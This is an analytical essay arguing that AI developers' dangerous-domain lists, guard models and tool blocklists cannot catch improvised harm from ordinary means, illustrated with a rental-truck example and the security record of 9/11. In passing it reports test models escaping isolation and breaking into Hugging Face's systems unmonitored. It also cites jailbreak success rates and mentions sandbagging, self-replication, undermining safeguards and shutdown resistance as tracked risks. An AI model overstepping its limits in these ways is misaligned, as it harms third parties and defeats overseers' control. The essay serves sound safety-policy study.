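# Why lists of dangerous domains fail against improvised harm from ordinary tools

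## Dangerous-domain lists and improvised harm

Leading AI developers try to stop people from using their models to hurt others, and their published safety policies start from a list of subjects in which a capable model could do unusual damage. The list includes biological and chemical weapons, usually hacking, and a few others. The developer tests how much a new model can do in each subject, then screens requests and refuses or restricts those that fall under the list. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers with policies of this type. Attackers have sometimes used nothing that such a list would contain. The hijackers of 2001 used airliners, and the Oklahoma City bomber of 1995 used fertilizer.

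One user might ask an AI model that can act online for help making a chemical weapon, while another asks it to reserve a large rental truck for Saturday and pay the deposit. Every major developer lists chemical weapons as a dangerous domain, and a classifier can recognise the subject from the words alone. The truck request contains nothing on any such list, and nearly everyone who sends it is moving house. But someone planning to run down pedestrians, as attackers in several countries have done with rented trucks, could send the same message.

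### Terms

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. A tool is anything that lets the model act outside the conversation, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a language model that plans, modules that take in text, images and tool results, modules that act, and a memory. They also explain that an agent needs different protection from a chatbot because a developer can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but nobody can filter an email that has been sent or a payment that has cleared. For example, a chatbot could explain truck rental to the second user, while an agent could also rent the truck.

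A dangerous-domain list is a fixed set of subjects, items or tools that a safeguard restricts because of the kind of thing they are. Improvised harm is serious harm that someone does by using ordinary, lawful things in a way that no restriction covers. A misuse path is the sequence of steps from the available means to the harmful outcome. In improvised harm, every step except the last may be legal and unremarkable. Some attackers choose ordinary means from the start. Others turn to them through displacement, which means switching from a restricted means to an unrestricted one.

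People easily confuse improvised harm with three other problems. One is jailbreaking, where a user wants something on the list and words the request so that the safeguard misses it. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 48 to 55% of harmful tasks when it had tools, and 73% when the testers added standard jailbreak wording. The truck renter doesn't need a jailbreak, because the request contains nothing to disguise.

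Improvised harm also differs from the invention of new weapons, a risk that developers already track. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts, perhaps hundreds of people worldwide, that a team would otherwise need to design a novel biological or chemical weapon. Improvisers need little skill and use familiar objects.

The remaining confusion is between accidents and deliberate harm. An agent with a harmless task can send money to the wrong account or delete the wrong files, and Li and colleagues report that even the safest agent in one study had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. Because a blunder and an attack can delete the same file, Li and colleagues sort incidents by root cause rather than surface resemblance.

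Harm can get past a list through a coverage failure, in which no category on the list describes the harm, or an enforcement failure, in which a category describes it but the safeguard misses it. OpenAI had a clear enforcement failure in 2026. In July it disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI had no monitor running on the model that escaped. A monitor is a separate system that reads an agent's requests and actions and flags those it judges harmful. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. This was not misuse, because no user had asked for the break-in, but the distinction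 between coverage and enforcement failures still applies.

Distinguishing the two failures is useful in practice because they need different repairs. OpenAI responded with more enforcement, making monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. Extra monitoring for hacking, however extensive, would not help in the truck case.

### The lists in force in late 2026

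The most detailed lists are in three voluntary policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, version 2), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. It was still using the old categories two weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as the company's first model at the highest level of cyber capability.

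| Developer | Misuse subjects on the list | Other risks on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation | Machine-learning research and misalignment |

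("Misaligned" means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

OpenAI gives the fullest account of how it chose. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
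- **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can head it off.

Capability testing is expensive, so OpenAI's criteria sensibly focus it where AI changes what people can do. But they exclude most improvised harm before anyone looks at a particular case. Anyone with a driving licence could have carried out a truck attack long before 2021, so it is not net new. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, well short of thousands. Under the criteria's wording, an old outcome could count as new "by that threat actor" if an agent let one person do what had previously taken an organisation,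 but somebody would still have to think of the pathway and build a test for it. OpenAI fairly notes that its wider safety work covers many harms below this bar.

How well a risk can be measured affects whether it is listed more than one might expect. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list, although few outcomes would be more severe. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and also cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material.

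Anthropic aims its policy at catastrophe in the ordinary sense, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. It promises to state its selection criteria in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, rather than in the policy itself. Those reports must cover at least the four entries in the policy's table. Google DeepMind organises its list around "Critical Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's commentary on the current version, describes these as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections.

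Enforcement begins with testing. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level in a category cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. For biology, High means the model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI describes three protections against malicious users: training the model to refuse, monitoring use to stop people before the harm grows too large, and giving access only to people it trusts. Anthropic relies on similar layers of protection for chemical and biological weapons. Its classifiers block requests, vetted users can get exemptions, and it pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

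Hacking has no row in Anthropic's table, yet Anthropic restricts it heavily. Safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access with less blocking. The programme exists because defenders and attackers need the same skills, so a rule based on subject stops both. A broad category also leads safeguards to flag or block harmless requests, even in a field where most people would agree there should be a category. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still trying to reduce these false positives for programmers who just want to write secure code.

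Guard models use a different sort of list. These classifiers sort requests and replies into hazard categories, and a company can run one alongside any AI model. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has fourteen categories, based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. They include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. The taxonomy covers the everyday range of content that a company would not want its product to produce, whether or not the harm would be catastrophic. A trained classifier has to be able to recognise each category in text. The guard model returns a label, and the company decides whether to block, warn or log.

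A category such as violent crimes is broader than a weapons list, because it describes an outcome and leaves the means open. If the truck renter wrote that he wanted to drive into a crowd, a guard model should flag it, whatever the vehicle. If he only books the truck, nothing in his text or actions fits the category, so even a better classifier for violent crimes would let the booking through. It is therefore more useful to treat this as a failure of coverage than of enforcement, even though the category describes what the renter goes on to do.

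Tool blocklists apply the same idea to actions. The operator of an agent lists the commands, websites, file locations or whole tools that it may not use, and software between the agent and its tools rejects any matching call. Operators usually pick items that they already know can destroy data or leak secrets. Matching is predictable, takes little computation, and does not require interpreting a conversation. But the operator of a travel-booking agent is very unlikely to block vehicle rental, because the agent needs it to do its job.

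### How a list grows

None of these lists is final, and the developers have procedures for changing them. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant, with an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approving the description of each threat. It also keeps a second list of "Research Categories", for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. Five were on it in version 2:

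- long-range autonomy
- deliberate underperformance on tests
- autonomous replication
- the undermining of safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Long-range autonomy comes closest to the truck case, since it concerns a model that carries out a long series of actions without human direction. But OpenAI defines it by whether those actions could realise a threat at the High level, so it still depends on the main list.

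At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so the process can be quick once someone proposes a change.

Google DeepMind has lengthened its list of dangerous domains. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, defined as models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights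 risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In April 2026 it added a further grade, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some domains, according to a later update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous domains five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed a response from society as a whole. The two companies were considering much the same ability but used different criteria for listing it, so an outsider can't learn much from either decision about how dangerous persuasive models are.

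The strongest outside pressure to look beyond a fixed list comes from the European Union. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also compile a list of other risks that a model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then decide which of these are systemic. In doing so they must consider possible sources of risk, including a model's access to tools.

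On paper, this duty could cover improvised harm. But the AI Act narrows it by defining systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could reasonably reply that renting a truck requires no such capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it complies with the Code and a similar Californian law, describes a broad process that draws on internal research, academics, industry bodies and governments. The process produced the same four categories that the Code already names. This is weak evidence about the quality of the search, since OpenAI may have considered other risks and set them aside without saying so publicly. Still, it suggests that a duty to look further does not necessarily lengthen the list.

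The severity threshold in that document is far lower than in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Oklahoma City bombing easily meets that threshold. The lower threshold therefore removes one obstacle to covering improvised harm, but a category that describes such harm is still needed.

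### Kind, affordance and intent

All of these lists restrict a subject, hazard or tool because it belongs to a certain class. A safeguard can also respond to affordance, meaning what a thing or a permission makes possible for a given actor in a given setting. Such a safeguard is triggered by what an action can bring about, such as an irreversible effect on outsiders, whatever its subject. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes danger in these terms. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder, whose rungs are an actor's money, expertise, access and materials. AI can add some rungs but not others, so the same model may take a well-equipped laboratory to the gate and leave a novice far below. Applied to a truck rental, an affordance-based rule would consider what the booking enables this renter to do,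 rather than the truck's classification as a vehicle, but a truck enables almost every renter to do the same things.

The remaining possibility is an intent-based safeguard, a rule triggered by evidence of the purpose behind a request or a series of actions. The booking contains no such evidence, so the evidence would have to come from what the user wrote beforehand or what he asks the agent to do next.

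## The argument that no list can be complete at an acceptable cost

A developer whose list misses the truck booking could simply write a longer list. The argument that this will never be enough has four premises:

1. A dangerous-domain list restricts kinds of thing: subjects, items or tools.
2. Ordinary things have harmful uses, and nobody can write all of them down.
3. Restricting the ordinary things themselves would mostly block innocent people.
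4. Attackers choose their means, so some will choose what is not on the list.

Therefore any list that a developer can enforce without turning away too many legitimate users will leave out some serious harm. Premises 2 and 3 cover the two ways to lengthen a list. The developer can add harmful uses, such as driving a truck into a crowd, but can never list them all. Or the developer can add objects, such as trucks, but would then turn away nearly everyone who wants a truck to move house.

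This conclusion is modest, since a list could miss some serious harm and still prevent a great deal. Premise 4 is also modest, because it is enough for the argument that some blocked attackers switch to other means, or that some attackers start with ordinary ones. How often blocked attackers switch would have to be measured. Premise 1 has an exception, since some guard-model categories name an outcome, such as violent crimes, but these categories also miss the truck booking.

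### Whether anyone can list the harmful uses

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has defended a general form of premise 2 that has nothing to do with security. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks whether anyone can name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. Someone could tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Stabbing an assailant is on the list as well. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, make three claims about such uses:

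- **Their number is indefinite.** It isn't 17 or 213, and nobody could establish that it is infinite. New uses appear as the world around the object changes. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection.
- **They have no natural order.** A person can work through the whole numbers one by one without missing any, but no such sequence runs through the uses of a tool.
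- **Nobody can deduce one use from another.** Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that its corners will crack a coconut.

Kauffman concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, or search reliably for a new one. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) gives the example of lungfish. Some lungfish got water in their lungs, and an organ that held both air and water could then evolve into a swim bladder, which controls buoyancy. The paper argues that nobody could have listed this function beforehand, because nobody could have listed all the environments in which some feature of an animal might be useful.

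Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) say in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that nobody can know the uses of a tool in advance, because they depend on the user's goals and abilities, which keep changing. The claim does not require the number of uses to be infinite.

However, the fact that uses are unordered does not show that they are impossible to list. A computer could print every English sentence of up to fifty words, and the output would include every use that can be described in one such sentence, along with a great deal of nonsense. Kauffman and Roli themselves mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book of 410 pages, and observe that only a reader's understanding separates a real book from random letters. The difficulty is therefore in recognising which of the printed sentences matter.

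Bugbee (2007), in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, reaches a similar view in a critique of an earlier book by Kauffman. Kauffman describes wedging his computer's power cord into a crack in a table so that people who tripped over it would not unplug the machine, and asks who would have listed this use in a description of the table. Bugbee replies that the crack's position, and its distance from everything else in the universe, are just numbers that one could record in advance. The record would still leave out the crack's relevance to a man worried about his hard drive. On this reading, premise 2 holds as a practical claim. Anyone who lists an object's harmful uses has to imagine the purposes people might have for it, because even a complete inventory of its physical properties does not include those purposes.

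AI might do some of that imagining. Researchers now measure how well AI agents improvise with objects, which Roli and colleagues, writing when GPT-3 was recent, argued algorithms cannot do at all. The materials for one such test, *CreativityBench* (2026), include instructions for a language model to write six uses for a single part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and to think through the conditions in which each would fail. A list-maker could borrow the method and would probably find uses that a committee had missed. The instructions also exclude uses "too rare or uncommon to be practically meaningful". That is sensible for a benchmark, but a list of misuses compiled this way would omit the rare uses that surprise people.

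### Functional fixedness

People also miss uses that are simple once someone points them out. The German psychologist Karl Duncker studied this in the 1920s and 1930s, most famously with what he called the box problem. *Thinking Outside of the Box* (Behrens, 2003) describes the experiment. Duncker put three candles, some thumbtacks and three small pasteboard boxes on a table among many other objects, and asked people to mount the candles on a door at eye level. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. One group got empty boxes, and the other got boxes holding the tacks, matches and candles. The second group had more trouble because they had seen the boxes as containers and were slower to see them as shelves. Duncker called this functional fixedness.

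Functional fixedness is widespread. Ebel, Völter and colleagues (2024) note in *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* that earlier studies found it in six-year-olds and in societies that use few tools. They gave eight chimpanzees a hose to drink juice through, while eight others only handled it. All sixteen then had to push food out of a tube, and the hose was the only one of three available tools that would work. The chimpanzees that had drunk through the hose took longer, and the gap was still there nine months later, although they had used it for drinking only five times. Five of those eight solved the task, compared with all eight of the others, but with so few animals that difference could be chance.

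None of these experiments involved people who draw up security lists, so applying the results to developers is an inference, though a plausible one. An expert who reviews a catalogue of ordinary goods sees each item in its usual role, like the box full of tacks. An attacker starts with a purpose, looks for anything that serves it, and needs only one use, whereas the expert has to find them all. Still, fixedness slows people down but doesn't stop them from finding new uses, and most of the chimpanzees eventually succeeded. A developer who spent more time on the list, or brought in outsiders with different habits, should find more uses.

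Behrens connects the box problem to September 11. He writes that the hijackers carried box cutters instead of typical weapons and realised that a fully fuelled airliner is itself a bomb. In his view, they exploited everyone else's functional fixedness. The comparison is apt, but he makes it with hindsight and offers no evidence about what security officials had considered beforehand.

Attackers presumably suffer from functional fixedness too. If most of them think first of familiar weapons, a list of those weapons will stop more attackers than premise 2 suggests.

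### Physical limits on severe harm

A defender of lists can object that most of these uses don't matter. No use of a screwdriver kills a thousand people. That takes a great deal of energy, something that poisons or infects people, or control of a system on which many lives depend. Few ordinary things provide any of these, and limits of money and skill rule out many of the rest. Bugbee's critique supports this objection. He points out that nobody can predict when drops will fall from a chaotically dripping tap, but everyone knows they won't turn into elephants. Similarly, one can put an upper bound on the harm an object could do without foreseeing every use of it.

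The objection is correct about most objects and narrows premise 2 considerably, though how much depends on the threshold for severe harm. Attacks with ordinary tools rarely kill thousands of people, the threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, although the attacks of September 11, 2001 did. Far more pass the threshold of 50 deaths in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*. AI cannot change how much energy a truck carries, but limits on planning and skill are less firm, because an agent can supply what a person lacks, often for very little money. Estimating the limits of each object separately can also miss harm from combining several tools.

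Even if physics does limit the ordinary means of severe harm to a short list, the objection supports lists less than it seems to. The list would be easy to write but hard to enforce, because its best-known entries, such as trucks, airliners and fertilizer, are used throughout the economy. Premise 3 addresses this enforcement problem.

### The cost of listing ordinary things

Objects differ in how adaptable they are. The psychology paper *How can I use it?* contrasts a string, which people can use in many novel ways, with a traffic light, which is more or less restricted to its normal job. But adaptable objects are also useful to many people for ordinary reasons, so a list that began with the most adaptable goods would begin with some of the most popular, rather than with specialised goods that have few buyers.

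An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that an AI company receives 10 million requests a day about some ordinary good, and that 10 of them are malicious. Putting the good on a list and refusing every request would stop all 10 and turn away 9,999,990 innocent people. So the company instead trains a classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces:

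- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The chance that a flagged request is malicious is therefore 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000), or about one in a thousand. The classifier performs very well, since the chance before the flag was one in a million, but it still flags about a thousand innocent people for every guilty one.

The table compares these rules with two others, using invented figures throughout. In the third row, the company has improved its classifier so that it flags innocent people a thousand times less often. In the last row, the list covers a rare weapon that only 1,000 people a day ask about, and again 10 of them are malicious.

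| Rule | Malicious requests caught per day | Innocent requests caught per day | Malicious share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything about the ordinary good | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Classifier, 0.1% false positives | 9.9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Classifier, 0.0001% false positives | 9.9 | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |
| Refuse everything about the rare weapon | 10 | 990 | 1 in 100 |

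By this measure, listing the rare weapon works ten times better than using the good classifier for the ordinary item, because the subject has already narrowed 10 million people down to 1,000. Listing does this without judging anybody.

Computer security has long experience of this problem, because attacks are a tiny share of a network's traffic. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the standard treatment, shows that on reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance. The same is true in the invented example, where perfect detection would catch one extra malicious request every ten days, while a tenfold cut in false positives would remove 9,000 alarms a day. A lecture in the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* uses a much easier case, in which 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is 90% accurate, yet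 about 92% of the alarms are still false. The lecture warns that people ignore or switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

The example's 99% detection rate and 0.1% false-positive rate are generous. If the classifier has only the text of a truck booking worded like any other, its detection rate can't be higher than its false-positive rate on that wording. It would need more information about the user to reach the rates in the example.

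A human reviewer who sees the same innocuous booking as the classifier is no better able to tell who means harm. If reviewers could tell, a thousand false alarms for each true one might be acceptable. At five minutes per alarm, finding each malicious request would take about 83 hours, which is little time to spend to save a life. The false alarms also multiply as the list grows. A list of a hundred such goods, each as popular as the first, would flag a million innocent requests a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for network operators, for whom acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies as a compromise.

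Much therefore depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Refusing them service or reporting them to the police would be intolerable on this scale, but a brief identity check might not be. Premise 3 is strong against lists used to block people and weaker against lists that only inconvenience them slightly, although a slight inconvenience will also stop fewer attackers.

### What an incomplete list is worth

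Lists are still useful. They are cheap because a company can train one classifier for a subject and run it on every request. A biology teacher can find out in advance which topics a list restricts. Outsiders such as regulators can check whether chemical weapons are on the list, send in test requests and count the failures. A rule that depends on judging each user's purpose is much harder to check this way.

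Lists also cover the subjects where one successful attack could kill the most people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people, and that improvised attacks kill 100 people a year. The pandemic accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year. A list that halved its likelihood would save 500 lives a year on average, five times as many as a perfect defence against improvised attacks. Few people have an innocent need for detailed help with weapons this deadly, so the false positives are bearable, as in the last row of the table.

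Even displacement can count in a list's favour. Someone who gives up on a pathogen and rents a truck may still kill people, but probably far fewer. Premise 4 treats the switch as a failure of the list, which it is for the victims, but the reduction in expected deaths may be most of what the list was meant to achieve.

An incomplete list can still be worth having, provided that nobody mistakes it for the whole defence. A developer that finds no listed hazard in a request has ruled out a few especially dangerous subjects but learned very little about whether the user means harm.

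### Listing what is safe instead

Marcus Ranum, who invented the proxy firewall, proposed a more radical answer to the problem of incomplete lists in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He ranks "enumerating badness", which means cataloguing known threats and blocking those, as the second dumbest idea. The first is the broader policy behind it, "default permit", under which a system allows anything not forbidden. Ranum would instead have the owner list what is safe and block everything else, an arrangement now usually called an allowlist, as opposed to a blocklist.

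Ranum's main argument is that the list of good programs is far shorter than the list of bad ones. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and by his account between 200 and 700 new threats appeared every month. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he argued that it would be enough to track those. He had also tried the approach on a bank's website. The client wanted to detect and divert known attacks, but Ranum persuaded it to divert every request that didn't match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reports that the site held up well for years.

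Ranum concedes that listing threats made sense when there were only 15 well-known ways to break into a network, because a defender could think about each one and block it. A post on the blog Coding Horror, also titled *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, likewise accepts blocklists "in helper roles for spot fixes", though not as the main defence. Weapons capable of mass killing arguably resemble the 15 break-in methods, since there are few kinds and experts have studied them for decades, whereas ordinary objects and their misuses are more like the 75,000 viruses.

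Allowlists work well where the owner knows what the system is for. The bank's website had a fixed set of pages, software could check each address against the list exactly, and the bank lost nothing by turning away the rest. Ranum expects some executives to object that a company network is too complicated for this, and he replies that a chief technology officer ought to know what the company's technology is doing. That is a fair answer to an executive, but people buy a general-purpose agent to do things its developer has not thought of. Kauffman's argument applies here as well, because nobody can list all the good uses of ordinary things any more than all the harmful ones. A general agent limited to approved tasks would therefore refuse most of the tasks that make it worth having.

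The approach suits narrower agents much better. A shop whose agent handles refunds can let it read orders and return money up to a fixed limit, and block everything else. This removes many ways to misuse the agent and gives up little usefulness, because the shop never wanted the agent to do anything else.

But an allowlist has a second weakness, which would remain even if the list were complete. It checks only that an action is of an approved kind, and improvised harm consists of approved kinds of action. A travel agent's allowlist would include vehicle rental, so the attacker's truck booking would go through with the others. The same weakness affects a less restrictive method that Ranum used in 1994 to search a firewall's logs. His software discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest, which revealed problems he would never have thought to look for. A monitor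 could filter an agent's actions in the same way, but it would probably discard a truck rental as routine.

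## Airliners and fertilizer: what the controls missed

Governments have decades of experience that bears on whether attackers choose what is not on the list. The US has screened airline passengers for weapons since the early 1970s, and the European Union restricts the sale of ingredients for explosives. Both controls start from a list of objects or substances. The attacks of 2001 and 1995 left detailed records of what officials had listed beforehand, what they had left off, and what they tried to add later.

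### Knives under four inches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the rules for US airport checkpoints, and the airlines carried them out. In 1972, during a worldwide wave of hijackings, the FAA first ordered airlines to screen passengers and introduced its rule allowing knives with blades under four inches. *FAA's exception for knives puzzling to some*, a Los Angeles Times article published in the week of the attacks, quotes a senior auditor at the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, who had tried and failed to find out why four inches was acceptable.

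The 9/11 Commission (2004), the inquiry that Congress and the president set up after the attacks, found several reasons why short blades were allowed on planes. The FAA did not consider them menacing, most local laws let people carry them, and metal detectors would have had to be far more sensitive to pick them up. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives failed because small blades were hard to detect and harmless items would have set off many more alarms, lengthening the queues. Premise 3 of the argument against lists, that restricting ordinary things mostly blocks innocent people, was thus a practical concern at airports years before 2001.

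The FAA also knew what the exception allowed. In a 1994 threat assessment quoted in the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, the FAA pointed out that someone could threaten passengers or cabin crew with the short knives permitted on board, but these knives stayed off the list.

FAA rules did not mention box cutters, but the Checkpoint Operations Guide, a manual for screeners written by the airlines' trade associations, barred them from the cabin. It allowed pocket utility knives with blades under four inches. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, an interim statement by the 9/11 Commission's staff, found that the guide did not explain how to tell one from the other. Screeners could also turn away a short knife that a reasonable person would find "menacing", and the FAA advised the airlines to use common sense. The staff concluded that this arrangement let the FAA and the airlines each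 deny responsibility for hard and probably unpopular decisions. According to CBS News' *Boxcutters Weren't Allowed Pre-9/11*, the guide also allowed scissors, darts, knitting needles and baseball bats.

Nobody knows for certain which knives the hijackers carried. The Commission's staff thought that several carried utility or pocket knives that the rules allowed. Hijackers had bought at least two such knives, which investigators did not find among the belongings the men left behind. If the staff were right, the checkpoint had a coverage failure, because a screener who found such a knife would have handed it back. Any box cutter that got through was an enforcement failure, since the industry's own guide barred it. The then attorney general said that some hijackers had used box cutters, so there may have been failures of both kinds. The staff leaned towards coverage because the plan needed all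 19 men to board, and the hijackers were unlikely to have counted on screeners being careless every time.

The FAA banned all cutting instruments within days. This closed the gap in the list, but a permitted short blade had been enough to take over an airliner only because crews cooperated, the hijackers could get into the cockpit and some of them had trained as pilots. A list of objects covers none of these conditions. The FAA's "Common Strategy" taught crews to go along with hijackers' demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the military, on the assumption that hijackers wanted to negotiate, usually for asylum or the release of prisoners. Early in 2001, when others proposed reinforced cockpit doors, the head of the pilots' union's security committee replied that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

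### Passengers the system had flagged

The airlines also screened people against the FAA's "no-fly" list, but it contained just 12 terrorist suspects, while one State Department database held about 60,000 names. None of the hijackers was on the FAA's list, although two were already in that database.

A second program, the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System, or CAPPS, scored passengers on their travel records and selected some for extra attention. It also selected some at random, and ticket agents could add people who gave them cause for concern. CAPPS or a ticket agent flagged about half of the hijackers:

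| Flight | Hijackers on board | Flagged for that flight |
|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 3 |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 |
| American 77 | 5 | 5 |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 9 |

These figures come from the staff statement of January 2004. The final report's notes list ten men. The tenth is Mohamed Atta, the group's leader, whom CAPPS selected, apparently at random, when he checked in that morning in Portland, Maine, for a connecting flight to Boston. A ticket agent had flagged two of the men on American 77, brothers who seemed suspicious and had trouble with identification. Excluding these three, the passenger profile itself can account for at most seven of the 19. Whether that is a good result also depends on how many ordinary passengers it flagged.

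The flags made no difference to the attack. Under the 2001 rules, an airline only had to screen a selected passenger's checked bags for explosives or keep the bags off the plane until the passenger had boarded. The second measure works only against a bomber who wants to stay alive. Four of the ten flagged hijackers had checked no bags, so the flag had no effect on them.

Until the FAA computerised the system in 1997, selected passengers also had their carry-on bags searched. The FAA dropped these searches mainly because it was worried about discrimination and delays, and because it saw the main threat as a bomb planted by someone who did not intend to die. The older rule might have unsettled the hijackers, but it is far from clear that it would have stopped them, because suspecting a passenger is of little use if screeners respond only by checking again for listed objects. A screener who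 found a short knife would still have compared it with the list and given it back.

### An attack that officials had imagined

Quite a few people had thought of an airliner as a weapon before September 11, so the official record does not fit Behrens's explanation, functional fixedness, very well. The FAA's security office had considered suicide hijackings in the US since at least March 1998. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes an August 1999 FAA intelligence paper that listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main scenarios. The North American air defence command had planned exercises around hijacked aircraft, but only ones arriving from overseas. Planners rejected an idea for an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, because they considered it unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject, a war in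 Korea.

FAA analysts considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely. They believed that Osama bin Laden's followers would hijack a plane to win the release of prisoners, and a suicide attack would leave no chance to negotiate. They therefore called it "an option of last resort". In presentations to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, the FAA said it had no indication that any group was considering such an attack.

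This was a reasonable reading of past hijackings. By the FAA's account, the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. No terrorist had hijacked a US airliner since 1986, and bombs on planes had killed many more people than hijackings had. A presidential commission on aviation security chaired by Al Gore reached much the same view in 1997 and did not mention suicide hijacking. But as far as the 9/11 Commission's staff knew, no terrorists had ever flown an airliner themselves, so an estimate based on past cases would have given this attack a very low probability however carefully the analysts worked.

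Suicide hijacking is an awkward case for premise 2, that nobody can write down every harmful use, because this use had been written down. The failure came later, when officials had to decide which of many imagined attacks deserved money and attention. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, and probably hundreds of thousands. Even with a complete list of harmful uses, officials would still have to decide which ones to act on.

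### Four steps for routine imagination

After Pearl Harbor, US intelligence agencies spent decades developing methods for anticipating surprise attacks, mostly by the Soviet Union. The 9/11 Commission found that these methods nearly always had four steps in common, then reviewed what the government had done about the use of aircraft as weapons.

| Step | What the Commission found before September 2001 |
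|---|---|
| 1. Think about how someone might launch a surprise attack | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists could use an aircraft as a weapon, or study the problem from their side |
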